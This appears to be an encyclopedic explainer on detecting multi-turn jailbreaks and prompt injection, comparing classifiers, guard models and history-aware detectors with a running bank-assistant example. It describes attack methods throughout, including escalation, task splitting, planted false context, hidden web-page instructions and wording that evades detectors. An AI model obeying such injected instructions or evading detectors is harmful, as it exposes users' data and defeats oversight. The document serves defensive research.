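# Detecting harmful intent across conversations with language models

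## What does it mean for harmful intent to be spread across a conversation?

Detecting harmful intent is the branch of AI security that tries to notice when somebody is using a language model to do damage, or trying to turn the model against the people it works for. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes more text. The companies that run these models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and add separate software to catch requests that the models fail to refuse. Much of that software judges one message at a time. It works when the purpose is clear from a single message, but it can miss a purpose spread over several messages that would each look ordinary alone.

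People who deliberately spread harmful intent across a conversation often succeed. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a proposal for a layered defence, cites human testers who, using several messages, got harmful answers to more than 70% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Single-message attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. *TRACE* (2026) describes near-perfect success rates for recent automated multi-message attacks on both open and commercial models.

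### A bank's support assistant

Suppose a bank's telephone staff use an AI assistant that can look up accounts. The bank has instructed the assistant to release account details only after the caller has passed identity checks. A clerk asks the assistant which checks a caller must pass, and the assistant lists them. The clerk then writes that a colleague has already done the checks with this caller, and finally asks for the account details.

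None of these messages would worry a supervisor, since new staff often ask about the checks and colleagues do hand calls over to each other. But the history contains no check. The assistant has only the clerk's word that the checks were done, and the clerk gave it just after learning what they were.

But an honest clerk might type the same things after a real handover. A detector that flags this conversation will also flag some honest ones, so it is probably sensible to ask for the record of the check before accusing anybody.

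### What the model receives at each turn

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, even though it looks like an exchange between two parties with memories. Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model processes. Software labels each message as coming from the user, the model or the operator's instructions, and joins the messages into one sequence, with special markers showing where each speaker starts. The model's reply is its continuation of this sequence.

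The model receives the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way. Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier messages are still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for all of them each time. So when the clerk asks for the account details, the model receives the bank's instructions, the question about checks, the list, the claim about the colleague and the new request as a single text.

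This mostly helps defenders, because the history is there at every turn and a detector can read it without keeping its own memory. But the history includes only what the developer's software sent. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, and developers have ordinary reasons to write them, such as showing the model what a good answer looks like. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The clerk cannot rewrite the assistant's side of the conversation, because the bank's software assembles it, but someone with direct access to the developer interface can.

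### Where a defence can sit

In *Cognitive Firewall*, a separate oversight model checks the incoming turn before the protected model runs. It tests the user's intent, the context the user has supplied, and consistency. If any test fails, the protected model doesn't run. The context test follows the security principle of zero trust, which is to accept no claim without verification. The clerk's remark about the colleague is the kind of claim this test is designed to check.

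Defenders can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well a pattern in those numbers separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Separation was best when the model had processed the full conversation, and generally got worse when the researchers deleted the history or squeezed the conversation into one message. The paper suggests that later turns in an attack may be blunter, which could explain why the signal grows over time, but this alone would not explain why deleting the history worsens the separation.

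A third place to check is the model's output. *Cognitive Firewall* runs a final test on each answer and withholds those that fail. *THRD* (2026) instead checks each answer after the user has received it and uses the verdict in the next turn. The reasoning is that one slightly too helpful answer rarely causes all the harm, but does show where the conversation is heading. This check comes too late when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

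Many assistants are now agents, models that take actions such as querying a database or sending email, and the actions themselves can be checked. At the bank, the account system could refuse any lookup that lacks a recorded identity check, whatever the conversation contains. OpenAI argues for this approach by comparing an AI agent to a customer service worker. The worker constantly meets people who may be lying, so the employer limits what the worker can do. Such limits make deception less useful, but they don't detect intent.

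Reading stored logs afterwards cannot prevent harm that has already happened, but an analyst has more time and material than a live filter does. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends using both approaches for AI-generated picture stories in which every panel is innocuous but the sequence is hateful. A live monitor would reread all the user's inputs before each new image, and a later analysis would examine finished stories already in circulation.

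### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One message from the user or from the model | The clerk's question about checks is one turn, and the assistant's list is the next |
| Session | One continuous conversation or agent run, which ends when its history is closed or cleared | Everything the clerk and the assistant write before the clerk opens a fresh window |
| Misuse | Use of a model by its own user for a harmful purpose | The clerk wants the account details in order to sell them |
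| Jailbreak | An input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse | The clerk's messages together obtain details that a bare request would not |
| Direct prompt injection | Instructions that a user types to override what the operator wants | The clerk writes that the bank's rule on checks no longer applies |
| Indirect prompt injection | Overriding instructions hidden in material that the model reads | A customer's uploaded letter contains a line telling the assistant to skip the checks |
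| Recall | The share of harmful cases that a detector flags | A detector that flags 9 of 10 harmful sessions has a recall of 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector flags | A detector that flags 100 of 10,000 honest sessions has a rate of 1% |

The last two numbers are of little use separately. If the bank had 10 harmful sessions among 10,000 honest ones, the detector in the table would raise 109 alarms, 9 of them for harmful sessions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious it is to miss a harmful session or to bother an honest clerk with a false alarm.

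Organisations define "prompt injection" differently. In August 2026, the security nonprofit OWASP ranked it the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The same article says OWASP includes any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to instructions from a third party, so it covers only the indirect form. The US standards agency NIST includes both the direct and indirect forms, according to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, and the table follows that wider usage.

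The distinction matters for detection because the user is the suspect in misuse but usually the victim in indirect injection. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a web page with invisible text that tells an AI agent to share the user's emails. A detector that checked only the user's messages would miss this attack because the harmful instruction is in the web page.

### The ways of spreading intent

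The most thorough review of these attacks is *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), which found 45 methods of multi-turn jailbreak in a literature search that ended in August 2026. Earlier surveys mostly sorted attacks by technique or by the attacker's access to the model. *SoK* sorts them by where the attacker organises the harmful intent, and a method can belong to several groups at once.

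Their largest group, dialogue escalation, covers attacks in which earlier turns change how a later one reads. Some escalate gradually. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector on several such patterns, including conversations that drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one over 6 to 34 turns, which makes it hard to identify the turn where the conversation became harmful. Other attacks split a task into questions that each have an innocent use, and only the combined answers are dangerous. Still others plant misleading context early and rely on it later, as the clerk does with the colleague. In an indirect injection, someone other than the user plants the context, so the session may contain no turn from the attacker (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026).

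The review uses the term "strategy refinement" for cases where the attacker keeps the same goal but changes the approach, often in response to the model's answers. In a log, this can appear as repeated refusals, each followed by the same request presented differently. Trajectory branching means running related conversations towards one goal and using what happens in one to steer another. In session splitting, the attacker puts the parts of a task into separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, so no single session contains the whole plan.

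Li and colleagues derive from this the idea of observation scope, which is how much of the interaction a monitor has to cover before the harmful intent becomes identifiable. They distinguish three levels of scope. Of the 45 methods in their catalogue, 6 are identifiable from a single turn, 28 need the whole session, and 11 need several linked sessions or branches. Identifying the intent in the bank conversation takes the whole session. If the clerk asked about the checks on Monday and came back on Tuesday in a new window with the claim and the request, part of the pattern would be visible only to someone who linked the two sessions.

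These counts cover published attacks, and researchers publish what is novel, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in practice. Sorting the attacks also took some judgement, and two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 assignments. Still, the figures suggest that a better single-message classifier would not be enough.

The content of a long conversation seems to wear a model down more than its length does. If length alone were enough, a defender could just limit it. Li and colleagues put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways: directly, with repeated rephrasing after each refusal, and at the end of a conversation that worked up to them from safe topics. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 34%, 37% and 96% on Llama-3. Repeated rephrasing added little on any of the four models.

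A second experiment held the number of turns fixed and varied the order of the preliminary questions. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions rose steadily in severity, compared with 48% when they were in random order and 46% when mild questions were repeated. The review reports that the rising order was strongest on all seven models in this test, but its own figures show that it only tied for first on three of them, all highly vulnerable anyway. The models in both experiments are also old now, and the researchers did not test branching or session splitting. Still, for the less vulnerable models at least, the order of the turns mattered, not just their number. A detector that only counted turns, or pooled them without regard to order, would discard evidence.

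Researchers also differ in what they count as a harmful conversation. Nobody can observe intent directly, so datasets use proxies. The hierarchical-attention study labels a conversation a jailbreak if manipulation got harmful content out of the model in at least one turn, and safe otherwise. Under that rule, a conversation is labeled safe even if the user tries to get harmful content for thirty turns and the model refuses every time. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, instead look for the earliest turn at which answering would give the user enough to do harm. The same detector can therefore have quite different recall under the two definitions.

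### Three questions for a layered defence

Designers of layered defences can check whether a message is suspicious, whether the conversation is suspicious, and whether the system is still performing its intended function, the job that the operator and the user have given it. A context-free classifier, a model or rule that scores one message without anything that came before it, can check a message quickly and with little compute. Checking a conversation requires a context-dependent detector, which uses the earlier turns as well as the current one. For the third check, designers can use a judge model, a second model that compares the conversation or a proposed action with the system's intended function.

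In the bank example, the classifier flags none of the messages. The detector might pick up that the claim about the colleague came straight after the list of checks, but that may not be enough for a confident verdict. The judge has the easiest task because it can compare the bank's instructions, which require a check, with the history, which contains none. It can stop the release without inferring the clerk's motives. The same comparison would help if the false claim had come from a customer's letter and the clerk were honest.

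It helps much less when the job is broad. A general-purpose chatbot is supposed to answer questions about almost anything, so when somebody splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, answering each one is part of its job. The defence then has to consider the whole conversation, or several conversations if the questions arrive in separate sessions.

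## What can a classifier catch when it reads one message at a time?

A context-free classifier judges each message, document or tool result separately. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier receives one piece of text, blocks it or passes it to the language model, and keeps nothing afterwards. It can catch an attack if all the evidence is in that text, as when a customer's letter tells the bank's assistant to skip the identity checks.

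### From text to a score

The simplest filters search for known phrases. Shire and Kim built a small one, with patterns for phrases such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. It raised no false alarms on their ordinary test set, but it caught only 3.5% of the attacks. Larger pattern collections do much better on crude attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran one on 8,276 attack prompts. It caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of attacks whose hidden instruction contained none of the usual override words.

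A trained classifier uses weights learned from labelled examples instead of a list of phrases. In a basic version, software turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word or pair of words in a vocabulary. Training gives each entry a weight, positive if the word points towards an attack and negative if it points away from one. The classifier multiplies each entry $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

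$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Suppose the constant is −4, the word "ignore" has a weight of 2, and the pair "previous instructions" has a weight of 3.5. Each entry is 1 if the word or pair is present and 0 otherwise, so a message containing both gets a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks it. But a trainee's message asking why attackers tell models to ignore previous instructions would get about the same score.

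A fine-tuned encoder depends less on particular words. An encoder is a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. For each token, it computes a vector that reflects both the token and those around it. To fine-tune an encoder, developers take one trained on general text and train it further on messages labelled harmless or malicious. A final layer turns its vectors into a score. Such a classifier is called semantic because it can detect a paraphrased attack that shares no phrase with the training examples.

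Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The usual default is 0.5, but researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of harmless texts, and then compare recall. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that there is an 80% chance of an attack. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold for each version ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed almost equally well.

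### Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely used classifier of this kind, in 2025. Its two versions are named for the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in their main layers, 86 million and 22 million. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives their total sizes as 279 million and 71 million, which is still very small for a language model. Both versions accept 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and score them in parallel, so the classifier may score one part of a text without the context of the rest.

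Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes a classifier that labels each text "benign" or "malicious". "Malicious" covers only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. Version 1 had another label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. The training data combine harmless web text and ordinary user requests with public collections of jailbreaks and injections, synthetic attacks, and material from Meta's own attempts to break earlier versions.

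Prompt Guard isn't designed to catch a polite request for something dangerous. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 36.7% of harmful requests, while Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 97.4%. Prompt Guard 2 did better on jailbreaks, flagging 48.5% compared with Llama Guard's 28.9%. A defender who worries about misuse as well as injection probably needs both classifiers.

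On Meta's private test of jailbreaks, the larger version had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 88.7% for the smaller version and only 21.2% for version 1. Outside researchers have reported much lower recall. Shire and Kim measured 36.9% for the larger version, and *WARD* (Cao et al., 2026) reports between 0% and 9.4% on five sets of attacks against web agents. Part of the gap may come from the default threshold, which produces few false alarms but misses many attacks. The rest is probably due to the kind of text, since a web page with a planted instruction looks quite different from a typed jailbreak.

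### Newer detectors

Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still presents version 2 as the newest, but other developers have released competing detectors. In October 2026, Liu compared fifteen detectors on the kind of tool results that an agent's detector has to screen. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, without using a language model, to get results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every result that changed as an injection.

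Of the two sets, AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The recall figures below are at a 1% false-positive rate, and the last column gives false positives at the default threshold.

| Detector | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA | False positives, AgentDojo |
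|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prismor (2026) | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

Horizon-Labs is the best of these for agents, but no detector does well on all three tests. A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text of the same form as its training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA examples. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new.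 In τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose wording was in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

Small detectors can beat much larger general models when the form does match. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters to examine one web page at a time. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, compared with 14.32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and caught slightly more of the attacks. Each attacked page had a harmless counterpart, so the detector could not succeed just by learning which topics attackers prefer. But its training and test pages came from the same collection, which gave it an advantage over GPT-6 Astra.

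### Why developers keep using them

The main reasons to use a classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 are speed and price. Meta measured 92 milliseconds per check for the larger version and 19 for the smaller, on a data-centre graphics processor. Groq, a company that runs models for other developers, charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger one. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took roughly 67 times as long as Prompt Guard, but it caught 83.0% of attacks, compared with Prompt Guard's 15.7%. A developer can therefore run the classifier on every message and save the slower check for suspicious cases.

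A classifier also needs no stored data after training, so it works on the first message and the developer doesn't have to keep a log of private conversations for it. Some security tools instead compare each message with a database of past attacks. Somebody has to maintain that database, and Munirathinam notes that it is useless against an attack unlike any it contains.

Finally, a classifier always gives the same text the same score, as long as nobody changes the model or its settings. Developers can therefore easily reproduce an alarm and test a new version on old cases. General models used as judges are more sensitive to how developers phrase their instructions. Fomin tried four phrasings, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

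### Harmless text about attacks

People who teach security, write policies or fix software often discuss attacks, using much of the same vocabulary as the attacks themselves. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless texts of this kind, including 872 selected by topic from public collections and 600 written to be especially confusing.

Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on an ordinary test set, where it flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) But it flagged 31% of the public texts about security and 48% of the confusing ones. These texts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday traffic, where attacks are also much rarer.

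Changing the threshold does not fix the false positives. In one version of the classifier, 32% of the harmless texts scored 0.9 or higher, well inside the range for real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on all three of their trained classifiers, and none brought the false-positive rate on the public texts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. Extra training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false positives on the confusing texts but left many on the public texts.

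The vocabulary seems to cause much of the problem. Even the phrase matcher, which caught only 3.5% of attacks, flagged 22.9% of these harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer, 15.2%, but it missed most of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

Some false alarms come from text unrelated to attacks. In one of Liu's banking tasks, PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms, gave a score of 1.00 to a tool's short confirmation that it had updated the user's password. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Most tasks need several results, so a system that stopped at every alarm would have failed 59.8% of the tasks. Other systems continue without the flagged material. In *RAISED* (2026), the software replaces the whole flagged result with a notice, so a false alarm can deprive the agent of information it needs.

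### Attackers who adapt

Most of these recall figures come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again until one version scores below the threshold and still works on the protected model. This is easier when the classifier always gives the same message the same score, because a wording that gets through once will get through again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against attacks of this sort. According to Munirathinam's summary, the attacks had success rates above 90% against twelve defences. The summary also describes an earlier study, where adaptive attacks got past eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. Not all of those defences were classifiers.

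*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also covers several kinds of defence, and reports that average attack success on one small protected model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the true difference may be smaller.

Munirathinam built a detector that compares a message with known attacks word by word, allowing for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 when the attacker knew its synonym table. Cao and colleagues tested WebAgentGuard, a larger detector that reads a web page along with the user's instruction. Its recall on one test set fell from 85% to 23% when they put text aimed at the detector in the page's code.

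Defenders can adapt too. Cao and colleagues trained their own detector on similar attacks, and its recall stayed at 100%. They then used an adaptive attack from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that rewrites an injection according to how the defence responds. It succeeded about 3% of the time against their detector and 92% against what appears to be the first version of Prompt Guard. Training on similar attacks helps, but an attacker can still look for something the training didn't cover.

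### The bank's assistant again

None of these improvements would catch the clerk, because the clerk never tries to override anything. Prompt Guard 2 would probably score every message near zero, and each score would be correct for that message alone.

A classifier with a broader definition of an attack might flag the remark about the colleague. About a quarter of the attacks in Shire and Kim's collection build a false context without an explicit override. But without the history, the classifier couldn't tell a false claim from a true one.

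Suppose the colleague did the checks on Monday and the history includes the record, but nobody did them on Tuesday. The clerk types the same request for account details on both days. A context-free classifier must give both requests the same score, so it blocks both or neither, whatever the threshold. Blocking both would stop the assistant from doing its job. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the two inputs are identical.

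An oversensitive classifier might raise an alarm earlier, at the question about checks, because the question mentions security. But it would also flag every new clerk who asked the same thing. A detector needs the earlier messages as well to distinguish Monday's case from Tuesday's.

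## How do detectors read the history of a conversation?

The simplest way to give a detector the earlier messages is to send it the whole transcript at every turn, so that it needs no memory of its own. Developers usually do this with a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Other detectors store a compact record of the conversation and update it when a new message arrives. This takes less computation per turn, but the detector can't use earlier details that are missing from the record.

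### Rereading the whole transcript

Rereading takes a lot of computation because of self-attention, the step in which a language model compares every token with every other. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, gives the example of 24 turns with 256 tokens each. Joined together, they make 6,144 tokens and need about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model. Processing the same turns separately takes about 1.6 million.

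A system that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes the first message 24 times over 24 turns. Software can often reuse the intermediate results from earlier turns, but it has to store them, and the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Probes don't need a separate reading, because they use activations that the protected model has already computed.

Sending a detector only the last few turns takes less computation than sending the whole conversation. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models both ways on 1,010 conversations, and none did better with the whole transcript. With only the last five turns, Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano rose from 0.58 to 0.65. IBM's Granite Guardian improved slightly, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard stayed the same. The paper's explanation is that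 harmless text dilutes the signal. That is a little surprising, since half of the attacks had seven turns or fewer, so the shorter version often left out only a couple of turns.

However, a fixed window can leave out relevant earlier turns. At the bank, the clerk could ask which checks a caller must pass, spend six turns on opening hours and branch addresses, and then claim that a colleague has done the checks. A detector limited to the last five turns would no longer have the question about checks.

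### A running memory

DeepContext, which the company Highflame published in February 2026, uses a recurrent network. The network keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far, and updates it after each message without rereading the old ones.

An encoder first turns the new message into a vector of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that matter for spotting attacks. The recurrent part then combines this vector with the old state. For each number in the state, it computes a candidate for the new value, $\tilde{h}_t$, and a gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the candidate with the old value $h_{t-1}$:

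$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

A gate near 0 keeps the old value, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Suppose one of the numbers tracks suspicion about identity checks and starts at 0. The clerk's question about checks produces a candidate of 0.4 with a gate of 0.5, so the number rises to 0.2. The remark about the colleague produces a candidate of 0.8 with the same gate, and the number rises to 0.5. A question about opening hours then produces a candidate of 0, but with a gate of only 0.1, so the number falls only to 0.45. The numbers in a real hidden state rarely have such clear meanings, but an early message can still affect the state many turns later in this way.

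The final classifier receives both the updated state and the vector for the current message. The vector is included because the mixing could obscure a single blatant request.

DeepContext's state has 2,048 numbers in each of three layers however long the conversation is, so the computation needed for a new turn doesn't grow. But DeepContext cannot go back to an early message whose importance becomes clear only later. Its published formulas also encode only the user's messages. In the bank example, it would have the clerk's messages but not the assistant's list of checks.

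Highflame trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian tied for second with an F1 of 0.67, catching 60% and 57% of the attacks. Commercial filters from Google, Amazon and Microsoft scored between 0.19 and 0.58. Albrethsen and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, but their other figures imply about 3.5%, or 28 of the 800 harmless conversations.

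DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor and 474 without one. Prompt Guard 2 took 4 milliseconds and Llama Guard 4 took 43. The paper lists Granite Guardian at 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another. The claim that large guard models are too slow for live chat therefore relies partly on a number that may be wrong.

It is unclear how much of DeepContext's lead comes from its memory. Highflame also tested it on single-message jailbreaks, where there is no history, and it beat the next-best detector by 0.98 to 0.88. Better training data or a better encoder could therefore explain part of the lead on longer conversations. Testing a version of DeepContext without the hidden state would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include that test. In addition, a third of the test attacks came from collections that Highflame had used in training, although the conversations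 were different.

### Comparing the turns with each other

Zscaler's detector, from June 2026, is a compromise between rereading the whole conversation and keeping only a summary. It works at two levels. At the first, an encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, with a marker for whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The encoder produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token.

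At the second level, a small four-layer network applies self-attention to the summaries, so it compares whole turns with each other instead of individual tokens. It takes at most 24 summaries, plus one extra vector that collects evidence about the whole conversation. Each layer then uses cross-attention to compare the summaries with the token vectors, which recovers particular words that a summary may have lost. A final step weights the turns by importance and produces one score.

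An operator could store the vectors for old turns, encode only the new turn, and rerun the small second network. This would require storing up to 4.7 million numbers per conversation, compared with about 6,000 for DeepContext, but the original wording would still affect every verdict. However, the detector drops everything before the last 24 turns and cuts each turn to 256 tokens, so a long pasted document would lose most of its text.

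Zscaler trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, three separate checks, any of which can flag it | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

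The paper reports an F1 of 0.9394 for Zscaler's detector and 0.8691 for Opus 4.7, a gap of 0.07. But the recall and precision it reports for Opus give an F1 of 0.84, which makes the gap 0.10. The published 0.8691 is the average of Opus's F1 for jailbreaks and its F1 for safe conversations. Zscaler's detector averages 0.9487, so it scores higher than Opus on both measures.

The comparison with Claude is still a bit unfair because Zscaler generated more than half of the test attacks itself and had trained its detector on the same kinds of attack. However, it removed test conversations that shared openings or endings with the training set, and it included over a thousand harmless conversations designed to look like attacks. The paper doesn't report latency.

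A false-positive rate of 2.8% is low for this kind of test, but it applies to whole conversations. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 harmful sessions among 10,000 honest ones, that rate would produce about 280 false alarms and 9 correct ones.

The most informative experiment kept the encoder and changed only how the detector combines the turns. When Zscaler averaged the turn summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. A version with self-attention between turns but no access to individual tokens had 90.8% recall and a 5.1% false-positive rate. Comparing the turns therefore accounts for most of the gain in recall, and checking individual tokens removes many of the false positives.

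This does not show that the order of the turns matters. Averaging hides one very suspicious turn among many harmless ones, and attention can fix that just by giving the suspicious turn more weight. A useful extra baseline would have scored each turn separately with the same encoder and raised an alarm if any score was high.

### Rules about the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), from the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses software to check whether a conversation matches any of the rules that people wrote in advance. The system has no trained parameters.

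The system processes a conversation in rounds, each made up of a user message and the reply. In each round, 52 text matchers for English and Chinese look for evidence such as a request for steps, a quantity or a refusal. Software combines this evidence into 15 yes-or-no facts. Six concern the user's message, such as whether the user pursues a harmful goal or asks to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or effectively refuses. The other two concern the earlier conversation.

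Ten rules then describe forbidden combinations of these facts. Four apply within one round, and six apply across two consecutive rounds. One of the six covers a user who states a harmful goal and then, in the next round, asks the assistant to carry on and gets detailed help:

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful goal} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{detailed help})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point", $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next round", and $\wedge$ means "and". Software turns each rule into a small machine with two or three states. The machine for this rule starts in a waiting state and moves to a pending state when the user states a harmful goal. If the next round contains both a request to continue and detailed help, the machine moves to a violation state and stays there. Otherwise it returns to waiting, unless the user has stated a harmful goal again,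 in which case it stays pending.

SpecGuard therefore stores only the current state of ten small machines and a record of earlier facts with the text that supports them. The record also lets SpecGuard handle longer gaps, because one of the 15 facts is whether an earlier round established the goal that the user is now referring to.

Every SpecGuard rule requires some help from the assistant, so a harmful request that the model refuses never triggers an alarm. In live use, SpecGuard has to hold back each reply until it has checked it. Exchange classifiers also need the model's answer, but SpecGuard can show which rule triggered an alarm, which rounds matched, and which words supported each fact. Li and colleagues replayed 1,652 of these explanations on randomly generated sequences of facts, and all of them reproduced the original match. This result covers only the step from facts to verdict.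 If a matcher extracts the wrong fact from a sentence, SpecGuard will still apply its rules to that fact.

The test covered 10,075 conversations in three collections. For comparison, four guard models classified each round separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if any of its rounds was flagged.

| Collection | SpecGuard F1 | SpecGuard false positives | Best guard model F1 | F1 with the four single-round rules only |
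|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.981 | 2.8% | 0.759 | 0.975 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.942 | 10.7% | 0.652 | 0.899 |
| SafeMTData | 0.939 | 3.6% | 0.717 | 0.877 |

The last column shows that most of SpecGuard's lead over the guard models doesn't come from rules about the order of events. On the Chinese collection, the six cross-round rules caught only 25 more harmful conversations. They were more useful on SafeMTData, where they caught 184 more and added just 5 false alarms. (At least one of the single-round rules uses a fact about the earlier conversation, so even those four rules aren't strictly context-free.)

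None of the guard models in this test were given the conversation history, so the comparison also doesn't show that rules work better than other ways of using it. SafeDream is a closer competitor to the rules because it accumulates a learned safety estimate across turns. Its developers reported F1 scores of about 0.90 on both SafeDialBench and SafeMTData, but they used their own test conditions.

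SpecGuard averaged 13.8 milliseconds per round on an Apple M4 processor, with no graphics processor. That figure comes from four processes working in parallel, so a single round probably takes closer to 55 milliseconds.

Anyone who can read the matchers can try to word a request to avoid them, as happened with the synonym table in Munirathinam's detector. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that explicit rules help defenders more, since defenders can inspect and revise them. None of the ten existing rules would catch the clerk, who never states a harmful goal, but the bank could add one that raises an alarm if the assistant releases account details with no check recorded in the session.

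### What each design stores and costs

| Design | Kept between turns | Work for a new turn | F1 in the builders' test | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in a guard model | The transcript | Read everything again | 0.42 to 0.65 (Highflame's test) | 43 to 125 ms for three guard models |
| DeepContext | About 6,000 numbers | Encode one message and update the numbers | 0.84 | 19 ms |
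| Zscaler's detector | Vectors for up to 24 turns | Encode one turn and compare the turns again | 0.94 | Not reported |
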